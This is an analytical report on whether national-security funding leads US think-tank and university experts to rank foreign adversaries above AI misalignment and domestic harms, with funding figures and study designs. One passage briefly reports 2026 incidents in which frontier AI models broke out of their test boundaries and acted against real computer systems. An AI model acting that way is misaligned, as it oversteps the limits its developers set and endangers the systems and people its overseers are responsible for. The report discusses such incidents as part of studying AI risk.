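# National-security funding and the framing of AI risk as geopolitical competition

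## The claim, the funders and the risks being ranked

Governments, companies and foundations pay for research on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, some of that money comes from national-security funders: the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and the contractors that sell weapons and software to both. Think tanks, research centers and universities spend it on studies of military AI, Chinese technology and the reliability of AI systems. Their experts testify before Congress, serve on commissions and take government posts, so how they rank the dangers of AI matters for policy.

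Critics suspect that national-security funding affects how experts rank the risks of AI. They say experts who depend on this money put foreign adversaries, above all China, at the top, and give a lower rank to AI systems that do things their developers never intended and to the use of AI against people at home. Defenders reply that these experts have seen more of what adversaries do, or that people who already worry about adversaries choose security work.

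### What the claim asserts

A falsifiable version of the claim is that experts who receive national-security funding rank the capability of foreign adversaries higher as a risk, and misalignment or domestic harms lower, than they would without the funding.

Researchers can compare the views of funded and unfunded people, but they can't observe the same person in both conditions, so a gap between the groups has several possible explanations. The funding may cause the gap, which is an influence effect. The gap may also predate the funding, which is a selection effect. For example, a retired intelligence officer who joins a contractor-funded think tank probably worried about China already. Security experts may also know more about what rival states are building. Finally, the influence may come from funders other than the ones critics suspect, since AI companies and philanthropic foundations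 pay some of the same institutions.

These explanations make different predictions. If funding influences experts, the same expert's ranking should shift after the money arrives or ends, whereas it should change little if selection alone explains the gap. If knowledge explains the gap, outsiders who gain the same access should adopt the same ranking, and the funded experts' warnings should prove more accurate than other people's.

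Selection can still affect policy. If funders mostly hire people who already rank adversaries as the main risk, those people publish and testify more, and the debate shifts toward their view even though no one has changed their mind. The claim as stated above would then be false, but the critics would still have grounds for complaint.

The claim also leaves open whether the resulting ranking is right, because money could push an expert toward a view that happens to be correct. Threat inflation, which means overstating a danger relative to the available evidence, is a separate charge that needs its own proof. Rankings are also relative, so an expert who grows more alarmed about Chinese cyberweapons may move misalignment down the list without worrying about it any less.

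### Who pays and who receives

The clearest case of national-security funding is a government contract. The Intercept (2021) reported that the Pentagon had awarded the Hudson Institute, a hawkish Washington think tank, about $356,000 that year for a report on aircraft defense. It argued that such contracts create a conflict of interest similar to the one created by gifts from contractors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which answers to the Director of National Intelligence, pays university and company teams for research. In the 2010s it sponsored a forecasting tournament in which academic teams competed.

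Defense contractors also donate to think tanks. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) lists Northrop Grumman, which builds bombers and missiles, as the largest defense-contractor donor to a group of think tanks that Quincy's researchers accuse of promoting the war. Quincy is itself a think tank, and argues for a more restrained American foreign policy. Newer contractors sell AI directly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, names the data-analytics company Palantir and the autonomous-systems maker Anduril as the two firms leading the growth in Pentagon contracts for AI specialists.

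Hudson is one think tank that receives such funding. A federally funded research and development center, by contrast, does research for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. RAND runs several, including centers for the Air Force and the Army. Universities host comparable laboratories, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, which does much of its work for the Defense Department.

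An institution's name doesn't reliably show who paid for a given piece of work. MITRE manages federally funded centers, yet it appears in the Quincy data as a contractor that gives money to think tanks. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, lists Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) among the grantees of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that recently renamed itself Coefficient Giving. CSET's research on Chinese AI and military technology might otherwise suggest Pentagon funding. The same foundation has funded RAND, so a RAND paper on AI may be funded by the Pentagon, a foundation or both, and readers have to check each paper's funding.

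Some companies are also hard to classify. Scale AI supplied data to commercial AI developers and, by January 2025, had also won a Pentagon deal. That month its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". A gift from such a firm could count as contractor money or as technology-industry money.

### The risks

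Adversary capability means what a rival state can do with AI, for instance in espionage, cyber operations or weapons. Adversarial misuse means deliberate harmful use of AI by any hostile actor, whether a state, a group or a person. Surveys do not always distinguish the two clearly. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. They offered "adversarial misuse" as one threat, with AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons as examples. A separate question on military AI included an option about adversary systems degrading US technological superiority. Someone who fears a lone terrorist with an engineered pathogen would choose adversarial misuse without expressing any opinion about China.

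Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control, which is worse, means that the system operates outside human control and people have no reliable way to regain it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, broke through the boundaries of their tests and acted against real computer systems. These incidents look like misalignment, but they fall short of full loss of control because the developers could still investigate and contain the systems. The IST survey also listed a form of loss of control in which humans gradually cede agency to AI.

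Domestic harms fall on people in the expert's own country, and include surveillance, discrimination, job loss and concentrated power. The expert's sponsor may be the source of the risk. When contract talks between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic broke down in early 2026, they disagreed over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. An expert at a Pentagon-funded center who ranks domestic surveillance first is partly criticizing the center's funder, while an expert who ranks China first is not.

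### Two meanings of "race"

People who discuss AI use the word "race" for both a contest and a danger. The danger, called race dynamics, is that rivals feel pressure to move faster and take less care. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the race as a danger in this sense, and adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the story of a race is widely believed.

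Politicians usually have the contest in mind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a hearing that May. The Republican Ted Cruz wanted America "to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell wanted "to win against China". This competition framing presents AI chiefly as a contest between states that one side must win. Someone can reject it and still rank race dynamics among the gravest risks, or think the race dangerous and still prefer to win it.

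In the IST survey, 54 percent of respondents said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent said it would reduce it. Respondents who expected an increase could still favor opposite policies. One might want restraint because they think both militaries will hand decisions to machines too quickly, while another might want the United States to stay ahead because they think better AI will embolden Beijing.

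Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the figure in both ways. They cite it after a sentence about adversaries eroding US technological superiority in their discussion of top threats, and alongside the finding that 61 percent want arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons in their policy chapter. In response to their open-ended questions, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others wanted resources to go to arms control even if that meant losing some capability. The multiple-choice figure does not distinguish between these groups, so it cannot count as evidence that respondents hold the competition framing.

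Warnings can also be read in more than one way. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents RAND's warnings of an "AGI arms race" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across all fields) as part of a narrative that drives competition. A warning about an arms race may equally be a plea to avoid one.

### A sponsor's stated ranking

For funding to bias how experts rank risks, the funder presumably has to prefer one ranking, and experts have to know or guess which. They don't have to guess the Pentagon's preference. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

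The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins". Just before it, Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that adoption rates are among the decisive variables. Just after it, he orders the department's chief AI office to set metrics for how fast its seven lead projects deploy their systems. Elsewhere he requires vendors to be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. He counts testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to remove, creates a monthly board with power to waive requirements not set by statute, and tells officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". New AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". In the Department of War's accompanying press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for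 research and engineering, says that "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

Hegseth never defines "alignment". AI researchers will read it as the match between a system's behavior and its users' intentions. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes it in that sense too, and reports that the Navy has since adopted the same tradeoff in its own AI strategy. Officials also use the word for agreement among offices, and that meaning is possible in a passage about cycle times. This is a judgment call, but the first reading seems likelier to me because the surrounding orders loosen testing as well as paperwork.

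*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled and should read: "The surrounding orders, which loosen testing as well as paperwork, make the AI researchers' reading the likelier one."*

Critics have sometimes overstated their case against the memorandum. Hegseth asks for metrics of mission impact as well as usage, but *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, claims that the memorandum measures success by the rate of adoption and not by performance. Hegseth addresses the department's staff and suppliers, and does not tell think tanks what to conclude.

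Five months later President Trump signed a directive with a different balance, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It also seeks a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and faster adoption, but it orders agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. An expert who wants federal money therefore has a reason to study misalignment, at least in military systems. Civil-liberties advocates think the directive does less to address domestic harms. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its assurances on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service.

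### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Researchers at the Quincy Institute make the general charge about defense money. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025), in *Big Ideas and Big Money*, introduced a public database of what foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors give to the top 50 American think tanks. The institute's *Who's Funding DC's Pro-War Think Tanks?* (2025) criticizes a congressional commission that called the threats to the United States the most serious since 1945 and urged a larger Pentagon budget. Some of the commission's members had ties to contractors and to think tanks that those contractors fund. The argument is about military spending in general, and whether it applies to AI is an open question.

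In the case of AI, critics blame a wider group than national-security funders. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, blames "industry and national security actors" for using the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules. The Transformer article gives technology companies the main role, and contractors and foundation-funded institutes smaller ones. Its author concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. If this account is right, Pentagon money may explain relatively little of how experts rank AI risks.

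Direct rebuttals from funded experts are harder to find than general assurances. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that IST's supporters do not determine its conclusions, and they defend their choice to ask practitioners by saying that practitioners confront the risks firsthand. Their survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. By the critics' reasoning, that funding is suspect too, though it would push experts to rank loss of control higher and China lower.

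## Theory: how funding could change which risks experts put first

Funding could change how experts rank risks in at least five ways: funders choose which questions to pay for and whom to hire, and experts may leave some things unsaid, gain access to classified information, and pick up new vocabulary. A list of donors shows who could have influenced an expert, but not in which of these ways. Some of these influences change what experts publish without changing their private opinions, so a researcher has to decide in advance which of the two to measure.

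### From the grant to the ranking

A funder who wants to know how many AI chips China can make pays an expert to find out. The expert spends two years on trade records and factory reports, then gives talks about them. She may come to see chips as the main problem because she knows so much about them, even though nobody asked her to change her mind. Historians have made a similar argument about military funding of physics.

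Health research offers some evidence that sponsors influence which questions researchers study. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of this influence in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. Of the 36 articles they found, 19 showed industry favoring work on products it could sell, according to a summary by the University of Sydney (2018). The review covers the choice of research topics, so it doesn't show whether funding changes how experts rank risks. The Pentagon also differs from a drug company because it buys AI rather than selling it, so a contractor that sells an AI system is a closer parallel.

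If funders shape rankings this way, an expert's topics should follow the calls for proposals, whatever their subject. Funded and unfunded experts who study the same question could still reach the same answer. The effect could even draw more attention to misalignment. In his 2026 directive, President Trump told agencies to prioritize research on controllability. If they fund it, their grantees should start writing more about AI systems that escape control.

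Experts may be hard to redirect, though. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers put the cost of a 30 percent change at roughly $4 million, far more than any common type of NIH grant provides. The American Economic Association's summary of his work adds that scientists respond much more to funding calls close to their existing work. If AI policy experts behave the same way, a call for work on China will mostly attract people who already work on China. Redirecting policy experts probably costs less than redirecting biologists, since a think-tank analyst has no laboratory to refit, but nobody seems to have estimated the cost.

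A funder can also support more of the experts whose views it already likes, without trying to change anyone's work. In that case, we would expect funded experts to have ranked the threat from adversaries first even before their first grant. We would also expect experts whose findings disappoint the funder to lose their contracts without changing their opinions.

Self-censorship changes what an expert publishes without changing her opinion. An analyst at a Pentagon-funded center might think domestic surveillance is the greater danger but write about something else to be safe. *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study based partly on interviews, found that money from funders with a stake in the issue has real effects on intellectual freedom in nuclear-weapons policy.

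If AI experts censor themselves, their anonymous answers should differ from their signed work. They should be silent mostly on subjects that are awkward for their own funder, and start discussing them once the grant ends or they retire. An anonymous survey might miss this influence entirely, because the experts' opinions never changed.

Some sponsored work requires a security clearance, which lets the expert read classified reports on what a rival military is building. She gets no comparable supply of reports on wrongful arrests at home, and AI companies withhold many details of their own systems' misbehavior. Her ranking of risks can therefore become lopsided even if she reasons carefully from what she reads. If this happens, her ranking should change after she gets the clearance, whether or not a grant came with it, and the rankings of cleared people who receive no grants, such as congressional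 staff, should change too. A detailed briefing on AI failures should move some of them back toward their earlier rankings.

Finally, experts learn to describe their work in their funders' terms. Someone who tests whether AI systems follow instructions can call the work "reliable military advantage" in a defense proposal and "alignment" in a civilian one. The competition framing would then appear in titles, summaries and testimony, while the methods, the recommendations and the expert's anonymous ranking of risks stayed the same. A researcher who counts mentions of China would wrongly conclude that the expert's views had changed.

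### Splitting the gap

In a hypothetical survey, 70 percent of funded experts and 40 percent of unfunded experts rank foreign adversaries as the top risk. The critics' claim depends on how much of this 30-percentage-point gap the funding caused.

Let F be the share of funded experts who put adversaries first, and U the share of unfunded experts who do. Let C be the share of the funded experts who would have put adversaries first even without the funding. Then:

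F − U = (F − C) + (C − U)

The observed gap equals the influence effect plus the selection effect. If C is 60 percent, the influence of funding accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap (70 − 60) and selection for the other 20 (60 − 40).

The equation always holds, because C cancels out. But nobody can observe C, the share of the funded experts who would have put adversaries first if they had not been paid. The whole gap would be influence if C were 40 percent, and selection if C were 70 percent. C could also fall outside that range. If a funder deliberately paid skeptics, C might be only 35 percent, and the influence effect would then be 35 points, larger than the gap. If C were 75 percent, funding would have made experts slightly less likely to put adversaries first, perhaps because a closer look reassured them.

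Even a correct value of C is only a net figure. An influence of ten points could mean that 15 percent of the funded experts moved adversaries to the top while 5 percent moved them down from the top.

The equation also assumes that funding does not affect U, but funding may change U too. Unfunded experts read funded reports and apply for jobs at funded institutions. If this makes them more worried about China, the gap between funded and unfunded experts shrinks even though the influence of funding has grown.

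Expertise is divided here between selection and influence rather than given its own term. Knowledge that an expert had before the funding counts as selection, while knowledge she gained because of it, through a clearance or two paid years of study, counts as influence. An influence effect is therefore not proof of corruption, since some of it may be learning.

### When a field shifts and nobody changes their mind

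In another hypothetical case, a field has 100 experts, of whom 40 put adversaries first. A new funder hires 40 more people who already hold that view, so 80 of the 140 experts, or 57 percent, now put adversaries first. The influence effect on each expert is zero, yet a congressional committee that picks a witness at random is now more likely than not to hear that adversaries are the main risk.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case in medicine. In the 1970s the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed, with many caveats, that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks. His group tested drugs by tracking whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the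 quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects, the companies canceled his contracts. The quicker method gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. A large randomized trial later showed that the drugs raised patients' risk of death.

Morganroth held the same views before and after he began working with the companies. Holman and Bruner argue that a field can go wrong in this way when its members start with different views, it rewards productivity, and a funder can choose whom to support.

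They tested the argument with a simulation of 20 researchers who choose between two treatments. The better one works 50 percent of the time and the worse one 45 percent. Each researcher runs trials of whichever treatment looks better to her, shares the results and updates her beliefs. Each also has a method that makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company then pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the worse treatment look better than it is. Their results carry more weight with colleagues, and they train more of the newcomers, who inherit their methods. Even modest funding made the group markedly less likely to settle on the better treatment, although it never changed how anyone reasoned.

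Adding an independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made things worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it favored productive. A foundation that gives grants to the most published AI policy experts could amplify the Pentagon's earlier funding choices in the same way.

The simulated company knows exactly how biased each researcher's method is, whereas a Pentagon program manager has to guess from past publications, so selection is probably weaker in practice. But cardiology eventually had a trial that counted deaths, and AI policy has no equivalent test of whether adversaries or misalignment should rank as the top risk.

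### Reverse causation and expertise

Morganroth's case is an example of reverse causation, because his views attracted the money. An expert who has warned about Chinese AI for ten years is an obvious choice for a defense contractor to fund. A study that compared only funded and unfunded experts would wrongly attribute her warnings to the funding.

Comparing the dates of an expert's funding and her warnings about competition with China can help show whether the funding influenced her, but the order can mislead. An expert who hopes for a grant may start giving these warnings before she applies, so the prospect of funding can influence her before she receives any. A single event, such as the release of an impressive Chinese model, can also raise both her concern and the Pentagon's budget in the same month, even if the funding did not influence her.

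Economists have faced this problem with far better data than anyone has on AI. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched donations from the foundations of large American companies to the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. A nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had donated to it in the preceding year. The economists controlled for the general tendency of some companies and nonprofits to work on the same issues, so a long-standing affinity can't explain the result. The company's and nonprofit's comments were also most alike in the year after a donation.

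Bertrand and colleagues still offer two explanations. In "comments-for-sale", nonprofits change what they say in return for money. In "comments facilitation", companies find nonprofits that already agree with them about a particular rule and help them speak. The economists doubt that companies can target nonprofits so precisely, but concede that their data don't rule it out. They add that either practice can mislead regulators who don't know about the donations. Similarly, if an AI expert changed which risks they put first soon after receiving a grant, that would be good evidence of influence but would not prove it.

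Defenders say that funded experts rank risks differently from unfunded ones because they know more, which would explain a gap without influence or favoritism by funders. If this is right, experts with the same knowledge should rank risks the same way whether or not they have national-security money.

Research on foreign policy gives some reason for caution about this explanation. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report the political scientist's finding that political elites and ordinary citizens hold similar foreign policy attitudes once one controls for their demographic characteristics. Kertzer's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps between the two groups to elites' demographics rather than their knowledge. If the same holds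 for AI, some of what looks like an effect of expertise may come from age, sex or education. But Kertzer compared elites with the public, not funded experts with unfunded ones, and his finding doesn't support the critics either, since grants don't cause demographic differences.

Another weakness of the argument from expertise is that an expert has to know about both risks to rank them. Someone who has spent a career studying the Chinese military may be right about every weapon but have little basis for ranking those weapons above misalignment. An AI safety researcher who knows nothing about the Chinese military has the same problem.

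### A study that could settle the matter

A convincing study would start by recording who funded each expert, when, how much they paid, and what share of the expert's salary it covered. Public records rarely include these details. Most think tanks that name their donors don't disclose the funding of particular programs, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021), the Quincy Institute's online magazine. Researchers would have to ask the experts or their employers, who would be less likely to answer the more they had to hide.

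The researchers would then ask the same experts to rank the risks several times, beginning before anyone applied for a grant. If funded experts began to rank risks from adversaries higher while similar unfunded experts did not change their rankings, selection alone could not explain the difference. Comparing each expert's publications with her anonymous answers would show whether she had changed her views, the terms she used to describe them, or only her willingness to state them publicly.

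The end of a grant can also help show whether an expert changed her mind or was humoring the funder. An expert who learned something from funded work should keep her new ranking of risks after the money stops, while one who was humoring the funder could drop it. The grant has to be over for good, because an expert waiting for a delayed renewal has every reason to stay agreeable. Tham (2020) found that laboratories whose NIH renewals were delayed cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point, and interruptions on that scale would put real pressure on a think tank.

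The wording of a question can also affect how experts rank risks. To keep this effect from being mistaken for an opinion, a survey might show half the experts "China's AI capabilities" and half "the AI capabilities of foreign adversaries", with the options in random order. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked about harms in two ways. When respondents chose from a list, the use of data without consent was among the top three harms. When they named their single greatest worry in their own words, only 4.0 percent of the answers concerned privacy. The two questions asked for different things, so format alone can't explain the contrast, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the question. The survey compared respondents across universities, companies and the public sector, but not by funder.

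Funding isn't assigned at random, and the nearest practical substitute is a cutoff. Suppose reviewers score applications out of 100 and the money runs out at 80. An expert who scored 81 is probably much like one who scored 79, except that she got the grant. If 70 percent of those just above the line later put the risk from adversaries first, against 60 percent of those just below it, the 10-point difference estimates the influence effect. The 60 percent estimates C, the share of funded experts who would have put adversaries first without the grant, which can't be measured with an ordinary survey. Comparing the rejected applicants with experts who never applied would give a rough idea of the selection effect.

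A lottery among good applications would be better still. *We don't know how to fix science*, in Works in Progress, suggests that agencies randomly assign scientists to different funding schemes and follow their careers. Researchers have rarely used randomized experiments to study grant funding, and a paper from Brookings (2023) discusses why.

Comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff measures the effect only on borderline applicants, who may be easier to influence than established experts. If all applicants adjust their views before applying, the winners and losers will look alike and the study will miss the influence. Rejected applicants may also find similar funding elsewhere, which could hide the effect. A contractor that simply donates to a think tank doesn't score applicants, so there is no cutoff to study.

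Sample size is the other obstacle. A simple comparison needs about 350 experts on each side of the cutoff to distinguish 70 percent from 60 percent by the usual statistical standards. The IST survey of security practitioners had 111 respondents. Rankings of risks from before the grant would reduce the number needed, and researchers could pool several grant programs, but few programs in AI policy are likely to attract enough applicants near the cutoff.

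A cutoff study tracks changes in individual experts' views, so even a perfect one would miss the effect of the 40 new posts in the hypothetical field above. To detect that effect, researchers would also have to record how many jobs each funder created, who filled them, and how those people ranked the risks beforehand.

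## Funding records: who pays think tanks and university centers

The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker is the fullest public record of defense money in American think tanks, with entries from 2019 onward. It covers organizations, not individual experts, so it can show that an expert's employer took money from Northrop Grumman, but not whether the expert knew or whether any of the money paid for her work.

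### How the tracker counts

The United States has more than 1,000 think tanks. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout started with 50, using a ranking by Academic Influence, a group that weighs scholarly citations and public attention. They replaced the foreign think tanks in the ranking with American ones that work on foreign policy. They later added 25 more, chosen for their revenue, influence and foreign-policy focus.

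The Think Tank Funding Tracker covers money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. The Pentagon has more than 10,000 contractors, so Freeman and Cleveland-Stout counted only the 100 largest defense companies by revenue, plus nine others that reportedly hold classified or intelligence contracts or give heavily to think tanks. Those nine include Palantir, the drugmaker Merck and the consulting firm McKinsey, so "contractor money" in the tracker doesn't always come from a company that mainly sells weapons. For example, RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, yet the tracker shows it taking at least $1 million from contractors since 2019, which would be consistent with its policy if the donors were companies like Merck.

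The tracker's three categories exclude foundations and most commercial AI companies, so it omits the foundation grants that support AI policy work at RAND and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The dollar figures are minimums because most think tanks report donations in ranges, and Freeman and Cleveland-Stout use the bottom of each range. If a think tank lists five contractors as giving "$250,000 or more", they add $1.25 million to its total, even if one gave $2 million.

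Quincy's tracker also uses only what think tanks publish or tell Quincy directly, and leaves out anything that journalists or leaks reveal. This makes secretive think tanks appear to take less money from contractors than open ones. The Hudson Institute publishes a donor list, and the tracker shows it taking at least $2.6 million from contractors since 2019. The American Enterprise Institute publishes no list, although a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

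A researcher who used the tracker to sort experts into funded and unfunded groups would count some funded experts as unfunded, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Think tanks that don't disclose their donors don't necessarily take defense money. The Heritage Foundation, for example, doesn't publish its corporate donors but says it has stopped accepting money from the defense industry.

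Quincy advocates military restraint, so it has its own stake in the subject. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout say they chose their donor categories partly because the institute aims to "expose the dangerous consequences of an overly militarized American foreign policy". Quincy's founding donors in 2019 included foundations backed by the liberal financier George Soros and the libertarian industrialist Charles Koch. The tracker leaves out foundation money of this kind. Quincy publishes its donors and gives itself four stars out of five on the tracker's transparency scale.

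The tracker's figures come from the think tanks themselves, so none of this makes them wrong. At a 2025 Quincy Institute panel, *Think Tank Funding in America*, Michael Hartmann of the conservative Capital Research Center praised the tracker's "just the facts" approach and agreed that its totals might be a little low. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout write that nothing in the data implies causation, and that donors may seek out think tanks that already agree with them. The Quincy Institute was less careful when it announced the 2026 update, suggesting that the funding might explain why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran.

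### The sums

Between 2019 and 2023, the top 100 defense companies gave more than $34.7 million to the 50 think tanks. Northrop Grumman gave $5.6 million, Lockheed Martin $2.6 million and Mitsubishi $2.1 million. The Atlantic Council received the most ($10.2 million), followed by the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS ($6.6 million), and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS ($4.1 million). Of the 32 think tanks that published a donor list, 20 had taken contractor money.

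The US government gave the 50 think tanks at least $1.49 billion over the same five years, but more than $1.4 billion went to RAND, mostly for research under long-term agreements with the Pentagon. That left less than $90 million for the other 49. According to Responsible Statecraft, about $51 million went to the Wilson Center, a Washington institution that Congress created.

The totals also depend on which think tanks are included. One of the 25 later additions, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, has received at least $40.6 million from the government since 2019. This is about as much as the original 50, excluding RAND and the Wilson Center, received in five years.

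The update covers 2024 and all 75 think tanks. Contractors gave them $7 million that year, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, and 30 of the 75 disclosed nothing about their funding. The original 50 together received an average of about $7 million a year, so contractor giving looks flat, but the comparison is rough because the sample and the number of think tanks that disclosed nothing are different.

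The figures for individual think tanks can be hard to reconcile. The Quincy Institute's announcement ranks the Aspen Institute third for contractor money in 2024, with $625,000, so CSIS should have received no more than that. Yet Responsible Statecraft reports that five contractors each gave CSIS at least $250,000 "this year", or at least $1.25 million in all. The two figures probably cover different years, because CSIS lists its donors by a fiscal year that ends in September. Anyone matching a donation to a particular paper or testimony would first have to resolve such discrepancies.

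### How dependent are the recipients?

A $1 million donation matters more to a small think tank than to a large one. ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*, *Atlantic Council Of The U S Inc* and *Center For Strategic And International Studies Inc* give the revenue and spending that the three largest recipients reported on their tax forms. Each percentage below is the tracker's minimum for 2019 to 2023 divided by the total for those years.

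| Think tank | Contractor money (minimum) | Total revenue | Share of revenue | Share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | $6.6 million | $69.2 million | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Atlantic Council | $10.2 million | $267.3 million | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| CSIS | $4.1 million | $295.0 million | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The Atlantic Council received the most money from contractors, but CNAS depended on it more. Dependence is probably better measured against spending than revenue, because one unusually good year can inflate revenue. CSIS, for example, took in $98.8 million in fiscal 2023, about twice its usual amount, and spent $55.9 million.

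CNAS also received $3,985,000 from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and other federal agencies in those five years, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. Federal and contractor money together made up about 15 percent of its revenue, though not all of the federal money was for national security. In 2024 contractors supplied about 10 percent of CNAS's revenue, a share that had hardly changed. Foreign governments gave the Atlantic Council $20.8 million in the five years, about twice as much as contractors did.

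At Quincy's panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a group that studies the sector, presented a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries. Most relied on their largest donor for 30 percent of their funding or less, while a fifth got at least 80 percent from a single donor. CNAS doesn't depend nearly that much on any one contractor, since its 10 percent comes from several, and losing one would cost it less than that. Losing all of them would still hurt, because they gave CNAS about $1.3 million in an average year, roughly a quarter of what it spent on salaries in 2023.

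Terán Valdez argued that a think tank's independence depends more on the terms of its funding than on who provides it. Short grants for specific projects leave researchers little time to develop their own ideas, whereas general support lets them choose their questions. If she is right, a contractor's unrestricted gift might constrain an AI expert less than a foundation's grant for a project on a fixed topic.

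The share of a think tank's total budget that comes from contractors can also hide one program's dependence on them. Suppose a think tank with a $60 million budget receives $1 million from contractors, less than 2 percent. If half of that goes to an AI program with a $2 million budget, contractors pay for a quarter of the AI work. The percentages in the table are compatible with both this case and one in which the AI program receives no contractor money.

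### Contracts and pass-through money

Unlike a donation, which supports an organization, a contract buys a product such as a report, workshop or briefing. Federal records list direct Pentagon contracts with think tanks, but the descriptions are usually vague. The Intercept found that the Defense Department paid the Hudson Institute nearly half a million dollars in 2020 for reports and workshops. It also found at least $1.1 million in Pentagon funding for CNAS. A CNAS spokesman said that the organization keeps complete intellectual independence and notes its government funding on its website, but he didn't say which projects the Pentagon supported.

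Pentagon money is harder to trace when a contractor passes it on. In 2018 the government awarded the defense contractor Alion Science and Technology $769 million for work with the Remote Sensing Center, which helps the military with intelligence from land, sea and air. Alion used a small part of the money to hire think tanks as subcontractors. Between December 2020 and July 2021, CSIS received just under $1 million, and the Pacific Forum, a think tank that favors more spending on missile defense and the navy, received $586,555. Three less prominent institutes were also paid. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a watchdog group, found these subcontracts in the contract records.

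The Alion money was about 2 percent of CSIS's revenue for that fiscal year, but it was more than the roughly $820,000 in contractor donations that CSIS discloses in an average year. Quincy's tracker leaves out funding uncovered by journalists, so it would include the subcontract only if CSIS had disclosed it.

A CSIS spokesman told The Intercept that Alion's money paid for five projects to help government analysts understand subjects such as Russian decision-making, Arctic security, China's ties to African security forces, and cyber threats. He didn't mention AI or identify the resulting publications. The Intercept noted that recent CSIS reports on the Arctic and on Chinese influence in Africa didn't mention Alion. This would be a failure of disclosure if Alion's money had paid for those reports, but nobody has shown that it did. The case is good evidence that defense money can reach a think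 tank by a route most readers would never notice, but not evidence about how CSIS's experts rank the risks of AI.

Federal audits offer another check on the tracker. ProcurementExpress' *Center for Strategic and International Studies*, which republishes audit records, shows that CSIS spent about $6.7 million in federal awards from fiscal 2022 through 2024. The tracker's minimum for CSIS must be less than half that, because CSIS isn't among its ten largest recipients of US government money since 2019, and the tenth, New America, received $2,675,000. Some of the awards may have come from civilian agencies, but the size of the gap suggests that the tracker's minimum is only a lower bound.

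### Universities

The tracker includes a few university policy centers, including the Belfer Center at Harvard and the Hoover Institution and Freeman Spogli Institute at Stanford. None is among the ten largest recipients it lists of contractor or US government money, though this may only mean that they disclose less. The tracker has no total for defense money at universities, and its think-tank figures can't be used as a substitute.

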